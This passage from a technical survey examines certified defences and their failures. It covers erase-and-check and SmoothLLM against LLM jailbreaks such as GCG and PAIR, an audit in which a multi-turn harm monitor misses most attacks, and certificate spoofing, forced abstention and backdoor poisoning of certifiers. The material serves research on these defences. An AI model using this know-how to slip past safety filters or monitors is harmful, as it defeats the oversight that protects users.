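The defence uses a safety filter, a separate program that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. It runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a chosen limit. It refuses the prompt if the filter flags any version. Suppose the limit is 20 tokens and an attacker adds 15 to the end of a harmful request. The version with 15 tokens removed is the original request, so the filter also checks that request on its own. The defence therefore detects such attacks at least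 as often, on average, as the filter detects the original requests. The original work reported certified detection rates of 92% and 99% for two filters.

If the attacker adds 21 tokens, none of the shortened versions is the original request and the guarantee no longer holds. A higher limit covers longer additions, but every extra version requires another run of the filter, and each run could flag a harmless prompt by mistake. Covering text added anywhere in the prompt requires many more runs, because a prompt of 200 tokens contains 3,810 unbroken stretches of up to 20 tokens, and only 20 of them are at the end.

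### How many changed characters disable an attack

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomized smoothing to prompts. The defence makes several copies of a prompt and randomly replaces a fixed share of the characters in each. The language model answers every copy, and a judge program labels each answer as harmful or not. If more than half are labelled harmful, the defence returns one of them. Otherwise, it returns one of the others.

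The idea came from an observation about GCG, an automated attack that adds characters to a request. Replacing about 10% of the added characters reduced its success rate to around 1% or less. The certificate turns this into a strict assumption called k-instability: the attack fails if at least k of the added characters change, and works if fewer do. This fixes the probability r that a single altered copy resists the attack. With ten copies, the defence succeeds if at least five resist, which has probability

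Σ C(10, t) rᵗ(1 − r)¹⁰⁻ᵗ, summed from t = 5 to t = 10,

where C(10, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of ten. If r is 0.60, the defence succeeds with probability 0.83, and if r falls to 0.45, with probability 0.50. More copies help only when r is above one half. With 100 copies, the first figure rises to 0.98 and the second falls to 0.18.

A small error in k can move r across this line. In the tests on Llama 2, an open language model, attacked prompts averaged 168 characters, 95 of them added by the attacker. Replacing 10% of the prompt means replacing 16 characters, about nine of them in the added text. The table uses these numbers and an alphabet of 100 characters.

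| Changed characters needed to stop the attack (k) | One copy resists | Ten-copy vote succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

(The formula for r in the paper has the number of replaced characters in one place where the length of the added text belongs. The table uses the corrected version.)

A limit on patch size defines a set of attacks, and PatchCleanser's proof covers every attack in that set. The value of k describes how fragile an attack is. It cannot be determined by inspecting a prompt, and researchers can measure it only on attacks they already have. An attacker may find a less fragile string, and the defence cannot enforce a rule that excludes such strings.

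As an empirical defence, SmoothLLM worked well against GCG. With more than six copies and random replacement, the attack's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, another open model, and from about 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. An attack designed against a differentiable stand-in for the defence did no better. Against PAIR, which rewrites the request in ordinary language, the defence only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Ten copies also take ten times as many model runs, and the damaged prompts make the model less useful. Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of characters replaced.

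### Measuring the assumption instead

If k-instability held exactly, an attack's success rate would drop to zero once enough characters had changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on Llama 2 and Vicuna with attacks built from 500 harmful requests. The success rate fell smoothly and did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacement, their fitted curve is

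success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

where k is now the number of changed characters. According to this curve, about 1.3% of attempts would succeed however many characters changed.

They therefore replace the strict assumption with a probabilistic one, that after k or more changes the attack still works with at most some small probability. A user of the defence picks an acceptable probability and reads k off the curve, which gives k = 6 for 5%. In their example, the attack adds 100 of the prompt's 240 characters, and the defence replaces 24 of the 240 in each copy. At least six of the replaced characters fall in the added text about 97% of the time, so a copy resists the attack with a probability of at least about 0.92. Ten copies are more than enough to reach their target of a 95% defence success rate.

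The vote formula assumes that each altered copy of every prompt has a 5% chance of succeeding. But the success rate measured over many prompts would also be 5% if one prompt in 20 survived almost every change and the rest never did. Voting removes almost all failures in the first case but doesn't reduce them in the second, because most altered copies of that one prompt would still succeed. The 1.3% floor in the fitted curve could come from either case.

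Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the effects of changes may not be independent and that the curve may not hold for other attacks. Both models they tested have only 7 billion parameters. The new certificate is more realistic than the old one, but its central number is estimated from known attacks, so it does not cover an attacker with a new method. PAIR already needs a higher k than GCG for the same 5%.

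### Requests with nothing to erase

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, published in August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested six defences against jailbreak prompts whose harmful meaning runs through the whole request rather than only in an added string. They used six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and 100 prompts, drawn mainly from more than 40 public sources. The prompts are fluent text, and nobody had tuned them to a particular defence. A safety classifier judged the answers, and three people checked a sample of its labels.

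Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down each defence's assumption and the pattern they expected to see if it was violated. For SmoothLLM, they expected that changing a few characters would not alter a prompt's meaning, so the vote would follow the undefended model. For erase-and-check, they expected that deleting more text would make no difference. The table gives the percentage of the 100 prompts that got a harmful answer.

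| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 |

SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt, with 10% of the characters replaced. The erase-and-check test deleted the last 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt, up to about 198 tokens on average, and the success rate was the same at all three lengths. In each of the 1,800 records, the shortened versions of the prompt were either all counted as safe or all counted as unsafe. This fits the prediction that the prompts contained no clean request for deletion to uncover.

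The prompts do not meet the conditions of either theorem, so neither result refutes a certificate. When nothing is added to a request, the erase-and-check guarantee is only the filter's detection rate on that kind of request. The reported rates of 92% and 99% were measured on other requests and do not apply to these.

The audit is weaker evidence about how much these defences help or harm. Four of the six models refused every prompt even without a defence, so the averages depend mostly on Granite and Phi-4. The researchers emphasise Phi-4's rise from 24 to 38 under SmoothLLM (p-value about 0.03), but this is the largest of 30 comparisons, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons. Erase-and-check can only add refusals, so the rise in DeepSeek-R1's rate from 0 to 11 must come from variation between runs or from details of the test program. Differences of a few points elsewhere in the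 table may have the same cause.

Pratap and colleagues also examined a monitor that scores a conversation after each turn and stops it once enough evidence of harm has accumulated. The audit supplied the stopping rule, which is the fastest possible in a certain worst-case sense if scores tend to rise once an attack begins. Of 6,000 four-turn conversations, 2,526 ended in a harmful answer, and the monitor missed 2,220 (88%) of those. It also raised an alarm in 15% of the other conversations, so an alarm was slightly more likely without a successful attack than with one. The stopping rule's theoretical guarantee did not help because the scores carried almost no signal to accumulate.

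In June 2026 NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every possible jailbreak. The proof is about attackers who may write any prompt, so it does not contradict guarantees with a stated bound. Erase-and-check with a limit of 20 tokens detects harmful requests with up to 20 added tokens at least as often as its filter detects the same requests without them. The guarantee does not cover longer additions or reworded requests.

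## Misclassified inputs that receive a certificate

A certified system computes a new certificate for each input it receives. An attacker who changes an image far enough beyond the assumed limit may therefore obtain a spoofed certificate, which certifies the altered image as the wrong class.

Certification never uses the true class. This makes spoofing possible, and it also means that whenever the smoothing procedure misclassifies an ordinary input instead of abstaining, it gives the wrong class a positive certified radius.

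The toy classifier from the first section shows how far an attacker must move an input to get a certificate for the wrong class. It outputs "A" at (0.6, 0.2), with a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.28. Suppose an attacker moves this input to (0.2, 0.6), and a person would still label it "A". The classifier now outputs "B", again with a certified radius of 0.28, and both certificates are true. Two certified regions with different classes cannot overlap, because the classifier would have to assign two classes to any point in both. The distance between the original and altered inputs must therefore be at least the sum of their radii. Here, both the sum and the distance are 0.57. An attacker who wants a large spoofed radius must therefore make a large change without people noticing it.

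### The Shadow Attack

Most attacks keep a change inconspicuous by limiting its norm, which doesn't work if the change has to be large. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, instead penalised the kinds of change that people tend to notice. Their Shadow Attack looks for a change δ and a wrong class y′ that minimise

L(x + δ, y′) + λ₁C(δ) + λ₂TV(δ) + λ₃D(δ).

The loss L is low when the classifier assigns y′ with high confidence, and the attacker chooses the weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. The three penalties are:

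- C(δ) grows with the average size of the change in each colour channel, which discourages extreme shifts in brightness or colour.
- TV(δ), the total variation, adds up how much the change differs between neighbouring pixels, so it is low for smooth changes.
- D(δ) measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ. When it is low, pixels become lighter or darker but roughly keep their colour.

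For example, raising every value in an ImageNet photograph by 0.03 changes it by an ℓ2 distance of nearly 12, over ten times most certified radii on ImageNet. The first penalty is small for this change, and the second and third are zero because the change is the same for every pixel and colour.

Against randomized smoothing, L is the average loss over 400 noisy copies, since a large radius requires the classifier to assign nearly all copies to the same wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the attack tries every wrong class and keeps the best result. It found an adversarial example for every image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. A stricter version, which changes all three colour channels by the same amount, succeeded on 98.5%. The table gives the mean certified radius with its standard deviation.

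| Dataset | σ | Original images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 ± 0.06 | 0.22 ± 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 ± 0.11 | 0.35 ± 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 ± 0.23 | 0.65 ± 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 ± 0.56 | 0.85 ± 0.44 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 ± 0.11 | 0.31 ± 0.11 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 ± 0.22 | 0.38 ± 0.19 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 ± 0.52 | 0.64 ± 0.32 |

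On CIFAR-10, the spoofed radii are larger on average than the natural ones at all four noise levels. The paper's text describes this as holding across models and noise levels, but on ImageNet the two averages are practically equal at σ = 0.25, and the spoofed radii are about 38% smaller at 0.5 and 1.0. This may be because the researchers tried only ten target classes per ImageNet image, since trying all 999 wrong ones would have taken too much computation. More targets might have produced larger radii, but the experiment doesn't show that.

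The very small spread at σ = 0.12 suggests that almost every attacked image reached the sampling ceiling. A ceiling of 0.22 would correspond to about 200 votes per image. If the images did reach the ceiling, the average in that row mainly reflects the number of votes, and more votes could have made the spoofed radii larger.

Rejecting answers with small radii would not reliably filter out such attacks. On CIFAR-10 it would probably reject more genuine images than attacked ones, since the attacked images' radii are larger on average and vary less. The filter would do better on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels, but the average radii there are only about one standard deviation apart, so it would still reject many genuine images and accept many attacked ones. Training the base classifier on adversarial examples did not solve the problem. For one such classifier on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5,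 the mean radius was 0.60 for genuine images and 0.65 for attacked images.

### Spoofing certificates from bound propagation

The Shadow Attack also works against certificates that involve no sampling. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked 34 published CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, half for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and half for 8/255. For L they used the worst-case loss from the interval bounds, which certified training lowers for the right class by adjusting the weights. The attack changes the image to lower this loss for a wrong class.

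For each group of networks, the table shows the average number of original images that a network classified correctly and certified, and the average number of attacked images that it misclassified and certified.

| Radius | Networks | Original images, right class certified | Attacked images, wrong class certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42.5% | 46.1% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46.1% | 50.2% |
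| 8/255 | 9 small | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 28.8% | 32.7% |

In all four groups, the attack got wrong answers certified more often than the networks certified right answers on ordinary images. The paper's text gives a success rate of roughly 15% at 2/255, which contradicts its own table. Attacking the certificate directly accounted for the extra successes over an attack that aimed only at misclassification, using the ordinary loss, which failed about 1.5 times as often.

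These figures probably overstate the attacker's contribution. Ghiasi and colleagues can count an attacked image as a success even if the network already misclassified the original. CROWN-IBP networks for 8/255 misclassify roughly half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so some of the successes may have needed no attack.

### GhostCert

The Shadow Attack's changes to ImageNet photographs are large, with ℓ2 distances of about 13 in two published examples. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, asked whether spoofing needs changes of that size. Their attack, GhostCert, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. It sets a firm limit on the ℓ2 distance and alters only the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier:

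1. A segmentation model divides the photograph into regions that follow the outlines of objects.
2. A second tool scores how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's answer. For a convolutional network this is GradCAM, which uses gradients, and for a transformer it is the network's attention map.
3. The attack keeps the five regions that overlap most with the influential pixels.
4. It then changes only those regions, following the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

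The attacker needs full access to the model and must know σ. Vo and colleagues tested budgets from 2 to 10 on ImageNet, using 100 images per combination of model and noise level. The defence had correctly classified and certified every image before the attack.

GhostCert's success rate against an ensemble of three smoothed networks at σ = 0.25 was close to 100%, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. Both rates are for untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong class. But the paper's appendix counts as a success every image that the defence no longer certifies as its original class, including abstentions, so the near-100% rate is an upper limit on how often GhostCert obtained a spoofed certificate.

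The targeted results are better evidence, because the system has to certify one particular wrong class. GhostCert achieved this for over 80% of images against the same ensemble at the lightest noise level, σ = 0.25, compared with just over 20% for the Shadow Attack. Its success rate was lower with heavier noise. In a test on 20 images at σ = 0.5, it was 30% with a budget of 10 and zero with a budget of 2.

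Vo and colleagues also attacked DensePure, which uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before a large transformer classifies it. At σ = 0.25, GhostCert's untargeted success ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the budget, compared with 30% to 65% for the Shadow Attack. GhostCert's spoofed radii were similar to the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller. Vo and colleagues still consider DensePure the strongest of the three defences they tested.

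### Budgets, radii and the number of votes

GhostCert's spoofed radius is 1.23 in both of the example images that the paper uses to compare the two attacks. The original images had certified radii of 0.40 and 0.58. The spoofed radii match because 1.23 is the largest radius that can be certified with the experiments' 1,000 votes per image at σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. All 1,000 noisy copies of each image must therefore have received the wrong class, and the spoofed radii would probably rise with the usual 100,000 votes. This limit also makes it hard to compare attacks by radius, since the Shadow Attack reached 1.23 in the second example as well.

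At σ = 0.25 the largest possible certified radius is 0.62, less than a third of the smallest attack budget, which is 2. If the attacker used the full budget, no original image's certificate covered the attack at σ = 0.25 or σ = 0.5.

Certified regions for different classes cannot overlap, which also limits the attacker. Spoofing a radius of 1.23 for the image with an original radius of 0.40 requires a change of at least 1.63, and GhostCert used a budget of 4. At σ = 1.0, turning an image with the maximum radius of 2.46 into a misclassified one with the same radius requires a change of at least 4.9, which rules out budgets of 2 and 4. This may explain part of the attack's lower success under heavy noise.

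The budgets are small relative to the size of the image, though. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a photograph, a budget of 2 would change each value by about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps, and a budget of 10 by about 6.6, both below the common ℓ∞ limit of 8 steps. GhostCert concentrates its changes in a few regions, so they are larger there.

Choosing the regions carefully mattered less than GhostCert's design suggests. In untargeted attacks on the 20-image test, altering a random half of the pixels worked as well as altering GhostCert's regions. Both succeeded on 90% of images at a budget of 10 and about a third at a budget of 2. In targeted attacks at a budget of 10, GhostCert's regions raised success from 5% to 30%, a difference of five images. GhostCert's advantage over the Shadow Attack in untargeted attacks may therefore come mostly from replacing the penalties with a fixed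 limit. The Shadow Attack has to balance success against its penalties at every step, while GhostCert can use its whole budget to change the votes.

Vo and colleagues also ran a user study in which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers chose the more natural-looking image from each pair of attacked images. At budgets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the workers preferred GhostCert's image 74%, 69%, 58%, 60% and 62% of the time. Each budget had only ten pairs, including one to check for careless answers. The paper calls the changes imperceptible, but the study compared two attacks and didn't measure how often people would notice that a single photograph had been altered.

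### Certified radii as a guide for attackers

An attacker can also use certificates to find smaller changes. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack that uses the certified radius at every point it visits. It has two stages:

1. While the image still has its original class, no adversarial example exists inside the certified radius, so the attacker can skip that distance. The attack follows the gradient that narrows the gap between the two leading classes, and takes a step slightly longer than the radius. Each step also has to leave every region certified at earlier points.
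2. Once the class has changed, the certificate at the new point guarantees that all inputs within its radius are misclassified too. The attacker moves the image back towards the original by slightly less than this radius, which cannot restore the right class, and repeats the process.

The second stage depends on a spoofed certificate, one issued for the wrong class, because the attacker uses its radius to move back without leaving that class. For the toy classifier at (0.6, 0.2), a first step 5% longer than the certified radius of 0.283 crosses the boundary. The certified radius on the other side is 0.014, and moving back by 95% of it leaves a total change about 0.25% larger than the smallest possible one. In real networks the certified radius usually falls short of the boundary, so the attack needs more steps.

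The researchers compared the certificate-aware attack with four standard ones on smoothed classifiers. The next best was projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient in steps of fixed length. Each pair below gives the certificate-aware attack's result first and PGD's second. Both measures of size are medians over successful attacks only.

| Dataset | σ | Success rate | ℓ2 size of the change | Size divided by certified radius |
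|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 1.82 / 1.96 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% / 99% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 1.90 / 2.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 1.56 / 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 1.56 / 1.77 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 2.27 / 3.11 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 2.57 / 2.88 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the success rates were similar, certificates reduced the median change by 7% to 15%. The attack was also faster, taking 0.53 seconds per CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, compared with 2.17 seconds for PGD.

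The much larger reductions on ImageNet, 44% and 58%, are harder to interpret. PGD succeeded on many more images there, and the extra images were probably harder to attack, which would raise PGD's median. Dividing each change by the image's certified radius partly corrects for this and reduces the advantage to 27% and 11%. The researchers were also able to tune PGD on only 50 ImageNet images, compared with 500 for their own attack.

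Another test used CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, a method designed to enlarge certified radii. At σ = 0.25, the certificate-aware attack and PGD both succeeded on every image, so their results can be compared directly. The certificate-aware attack's median change was 19% smaller than PGD's. At σ = 1.0, the certificate-aware attack succeeded on 59% of images and PGD on 98%. The certificate-aware attack's successful changes were smaller than PGD's in absolute terms, but almost four times as large relative to the certified radius.

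The comparison does not isolate the value of the certificates. PGD as described does not move a successful image back towards the original. An attacker could add this step without any certificate, by testing points on the line between the two images and keeping the misclassified point closest to the original. Cullen and colleagues did not report such a baseline, so some of the gain may come from this step rather than from the certificates.

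Two earlier attacks use certificates to select their targets. *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (2023) attacks models that assign a class to every pixel. It computes a certified radius for each pixel and concentrates on those with the smallest radii, which makes the model misclassify more pixels than ordinary PGD does. *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (2023) applies the same idea to graphs, such as networks of linked documents, by focusing the attacker's budget on the nodes with the weakest certificates.

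Keeping the radii secret achieves little on its own, because in randomized smoothing anyone who knows σ can calculate the radius from the vote shares. An attacker who doesn't know σ can guess it. In some of the experiments by Cullen and colleagues, the attack still beat the alternatives when the guess was 50% too high. They therefore recommend releasing only the predicted class. An attacker could still train a substitute model and compute certificates on that, though this would take more effort.

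Keeping the radii secret does little to prevent the tested attack, because the attack needs gradients from the model, and someone with a full copy of the model can compute the radii by running the certification procedure on any image. Withholding radii and vote shares mainly hinders outsiders who can only send queries, and Cullen and colleagues left the effectiveness of that defence to future work.

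### What a certificate for an altered image proves

All three groups of researchers state that their attacks leave the certificates valid. The original image keeps its class throughout its certified region, and the altered image keeps its wrong class throughout its own. The attacks by Cullen and colleagues also help measure how tight the proofs are. At σ = 0.5, the group found an adversarial example within 1.56 times the certified radius for half of the successfully attacked CIFAR-10 images, so the best possible certificate for those images could be at most 56% larger.

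This reply fully defends the mathematics, but it gives little reassurance to an operator who receives only the altered image. Suppose the system certifies that image as class B with radius R. If the attacker moved it by less than R, the original was inside the certified region, and the classifier would have assigned it B as well. The certificate therefore proves that either the attack didn't change the answer or the attacker moved the image by at least R. The operator can't tell from the certificate which happened, and can't rule out an ordinary classification error.

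How useful this is depends on how visible a change of size R would be. On an ImageNet photograph, a radius of 1.23 only forces the attacker to make a change averaging less than one brightness step per value, which nobody would notice. GhostCert's example, with a change of 4, easily exceeds that radius. A much larger radius would force more conspicuous changes, although the Shadow Attack's smooth changes of about 13 show that even an ℓ2 distance ten times as large need not look suspicious. If the radius is very large, the certified region can include images that people put in another class, as Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST.

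A large radius may be a useful sign of a correct answer on ordinary photographs, since none of these experiments tested how often natural mistakes receive large radii. It is unreliable when an attacker has chosen the image to produce a large radius. Comparing the received image with the original would expose the attack, but an operator who had the original would not need to classify the altered copy.

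## Attacks that shrink certificates or force abstention

A certified system can run its certifier on every input and answer only if the certifier succeeds. Otherwise it abstains and passes the input to a fallback, such as a simpler program or a person. An attacker can therefore make the system useless without changing any of its answers, by making the certifier fail often enough. GhostCert's untargeted success rates include images on which the defence merely abstained.

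*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), which defends research on certificates, formally proves that if a check at radius ε succeeds, an attacker who moved the input by at most ε cannot have changed the model's answer. A failed check proves nothing, and the paper notes that attackers can exploit this to make a model less useful.

### Moving an input until the check fails

In *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed that these run-time checks are inherently over-cautious, even with a complete verifier, because they reject inputs that the model classifies the same way as every genuine input within ε.

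A classifier on a number line shows how this happens. It returns "A" to the left of 0 and "B" to the right, and ε is 1. Genuine inputs occur only at −1.5 and below or at 1.5 and above. The input −1.5 passes the check because the classifier returns "A" everywhere from −2.5 to −0.5. An attacker moves it by 0.8, to −0.7. The classifier still returns "A", but the check now covers −1.7 to 0.3, which includes points in class "B". The system abstains, although no genuine input lies near those points, because the certifier has no information about which points are genuine and has to treat them all alike.

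To be safe from this attack, an input must be more than 2ε from the decision boundary. If the nearest point of another class is between ε and 2ε away, the attacker can move the input ε straight towards it, which leaves a distance of less than ε, so the check fails. For all genuine inputs to be safe, those of different classes must therefore be at least 4ε apart, whereas ordinary certified robustness needs a gap of only 2ε.

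Leino and colleagues successfully used such attacks against leading certified defences. *Research Statement*, a summary of work by Mangal, one of the researchers, describes the resulting loss of usefulness as drastic.

Certified accuracy at two radii gives a rough estimate of how many correct answers an attacker could turn into abstentions. For the CIFAR-10 classifier that Sun and colleagues trained with noise of σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 45.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 23.7% at 1.0. If the system always answers, attacks of up to 0.5 cannot push its accuracy below 45.7%, apart from sampling error. If it abstains whenever the certified radius is below 0.5, only the 23.7% of images certified at 1.0 are sure to get a correct answer under the same attacks. The other 22% pass the check when unaltered, but an attacker may be able to make the system reject them. That 22% is an upper limit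 on the certified answers lost, because votes in a real network may fall more slowly than the smoothing theorem allows for.

Even with a perfect certifier, a system that uses the run-time check gives fewer correct answers in the worst case than one that always answers. In return, the operator knows which answers an attack of the assumed size cannot have changed, whereas nobody can tell which answers are correct when the system always answers.

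A better verifier recovers only some of the lost answers. Mangal describes a run-time certifier that combines fast approximate methods with an exact one, which can avoid abstentions caused by loose bounds. However, an exact verifier also rejects the input at −0.7. Training the network to be robust at 2ε and checking at ε addresses the cause, because an input that is robust at 2ε is still robust at ε after any allowed move.

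Training at a larger radius reduces the share of certified inputs more on some tasks than on others. In the MNIST experiments described below, CROWN-IBP networks certified 97.3% of images when trained and tested at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02, and 95.7% at 0.04. On German traffic signs, the share fell from 83.2% at 0.005 to 73.4% at 0.01. An operator who trained for 0.01 and checked at 0.005 could expect roughly 73% of signs to withstand forced abstention. This is an estimate because the linear bounds in these experiments can occasionally fail to certify a small box inside a larger one that they certified.

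### The fallback as a target

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, examined what happens to the whole system when the model abstains. Some fallbacks keep answering, but less accurately. If a is the share of inputs on which the model abstains, the system's average usefulness is

(1 − a) × usefulness of the model + a × usefulness of the fallback.

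Other fallbacks preserve accuracy but take longer or cost more. The model always runs first, so the average cost is

cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback.

A person needs at least a few seconds to classify an image, about a thousand times as long as a network, so even a small rise in the abstention rate can account for most of the total classification time. Using a slower, more precise certifier can also add long delays. According to *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, leading verifiers needed up to five minutes per input to finish on at most 80% of inputs, for a small network that had not been trained for certification. The paper describes Lipschitz certificates as best suited to run-time checks, because the operator can compute the network's Lipschitz constant in advance.

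Refusing to act is easy, but it can be what the attacker wants. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that hands control to the driver whenever it cannot certify its reading of a road sign. An attacker who can make certification fail with a sticker can disable self-driving wherever the sticker appears.

Another fallback is a cascade, which tries several certified models in order and returns the first certified answer. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the combined certificate is unsound, even if each model's own certificates are valid.

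The number line again shows why. Let ε be 1, let the first model be the classifier with its boundary at 0, and let the second model return "A" for every input. At 1.1, the first model certifies "B", and the cascade returns it. At 0.9, the first model cannot certify its answer, so the cascade moves on to the second model, which certifies "A" at any radius. The cascade returns "A" at 0.9 with a certificate of radius 1, although it returns "B" at 1.1, only 0.2 away.

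Unlike the forced abstentions above, this is a false certificate, and it gives the attacker a wrong answer instead of a refusal. Moving the input from 1.1 to 0.9 makes the first model abstain, which changes the cascade's answer. Mangal reports that attackers can exploit this weakness in practice. A sound cascade would have to prove that the choice of model stays the same throughout the certified region, or that every model it might choose there gives the same class. Dual smoothing proves that its choice of σ stays the same throughout the certified region.

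### Triggers that make the certifier fail

An attacker who can influence training can reuse one change across inputs instead of searching for a new one each time. Lorenz and colleagues planted backdoors that make certification fail when an image contains a trigger but leave the network's behaviour on ordinary images almost unchanged. Their trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the top-left corner. On an MNIST digit, it turns black pixels white, a change of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, so certificates of radius 0.05 or less for the original digit do not cover the altered image.

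They tested two levels of access. In the direct attack, the attacker trains the network and supplies it to the victim. The training loss has three parts: the ordinary loss on clean images, the CROWN-IBP loss that makes those images certifiable, and a backdoor loss on triggered images. The backdoor loss is

max(0, smallest value of [lower bound for the right class − upper bound for another class]).

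The certified radius reaches zero once the upper bound for some wrong class is at least as high as the lower bound for the right class, at which point the certifier can no longer prove the right answer.

In the indirect attack, the victim trains the network, and the attacker only adds images to the training data. These images contain the trigger and have random labels. The network cannot learn a consistent label for them, so its class scores stay close together and the margin is rarely large enough to certify.

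The table shows the percentage of predictions certified when the attacker added poisoned images equal to 1% of the training set. The figures include all certified predictions, correct or not.

| Task and ℓ∞ radius | Training method | Clean images, no attack | Clean images, poisoned network | Triggered images, poisoned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | ordinary | 87.5 | 86.6 | 15.6 |
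| MNIST, 0.02 | adversarial | 92.1 | 91.5 | 15.7 |
| MNIST, 0.02 | CROWN-IBP | 97.3 | 97.2 | 33.8 |
| MNIST, 0.05 | CROWN-IBP | 94.8 | 94.8 | 93.6 |
| Traffic signs, 0.005 | ordinary | 46.7 | 38.4 | 13.1 |
| Traffic signs, 0.005 | adversarial | 62.5 | 56.4 | 17.5 |
| Traffic signs, 0.005 | CROWN-IBP | 83.2 | 82.2 | 40.8 |

An operator who measures certified robustness on clean MNIST images would see almost no difference between the poisoned and unpoisoned networks. The differences on traffic signs are larger, except with CROWN-IBP. The trigger had practically no effect on the unpoisoned networks in either task.

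With CROWN-IBP on MNIST at 0.02, the trigger raises the abstention rate from 2.8% to 66.2%. If every image carried the trigger, human reviewers handling the abstentions would get about 24 times as many images as normal. If a tenth of the images carried it, the abstention rate would be about 9%, and the reviewers' workload would be more than three times the normal level.

The attack can work with fewer poisoned images. In a separate test with ordinary training at a radius of 0.02, poison equal to 0.5% of the training set reduced certification on triggered images from 88.3% to 8.9%, and 1% reduced it to 3.5%. The main experiment gave 15.6% for the same settings, so the result varies considerably between training runs.

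The paper's abstract attributes a drop of up to 95 percentage points to 1% poisoned data, but its tables show that drop only for the direct attack, in which the attacker controls the whole training process. The largest drop from poisoning alone is about 85 points, in the separate test with ordinary training. In the 95-point case, the attacker also trained the network to classify triggered images correctly. The network did so 98.6% of the time, but none of these predictions could be certified at a radius of 0.05. At a radius of 0.01, this attack had little effect, and 95.7% were still certified.

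CROWN-IBP at a radius of 0.05 looks like an exception, since 93.6% of triggered images keep a certificate. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this kind of training favours robust predictions so strongly that the network consistently predicts one arbitrary class. Accuracy on triggered images averaged only 8.8% over the five radii tested, so it was at most 44% at 0.05. At least about half of the triggered images must therefore have received a spoofed certificate, which is worse for the operator than an abstention.

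Most of the evidence comes from small networks. On a larger convolutional network for traffic signs, the attack lowered the certification rate from 50% to 32% at a radius of 0.003. The certifier already failed to certify half of the clean images, so the attack had fewer certificates to remove.

### Poisoning a whole class

In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) attacked randomized smoothing to shrink the certified radius of every ordinary image in one class, without using a trigger. The attacker slightly alters training images of that class but leaves their labels correct, so a person checking the data would see nothing wrong.

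Existing data poisons did not work well against training methods used for randomized smoothing. One poison designed against ordinary training cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on the target class from 92.7% to 0.4%. When the victim trained with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25 instead, accuracy hardly changed, going from 88.8% to 88.4%, and it did not fall with MACER. With SmoothAdv, which trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 75.0%, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs.

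Mehra and colleagues therefore built the victim's training method into the attack, as two nested optimisation problems:

1. The inner problem trains a network on the clean and poisoned images with the method the victim is expected to use.
2. The outer problem adjusts the poisoned images to lower the trained network's average certified radius (ACR) on separate images of the target class. Each pixel may move only by a small fixed amount.

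The attack follows gradients, but a vote count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The researchers therefore replaced the count with the network's probability for the class, averaged over noisy copies, because this average changes smoothly.

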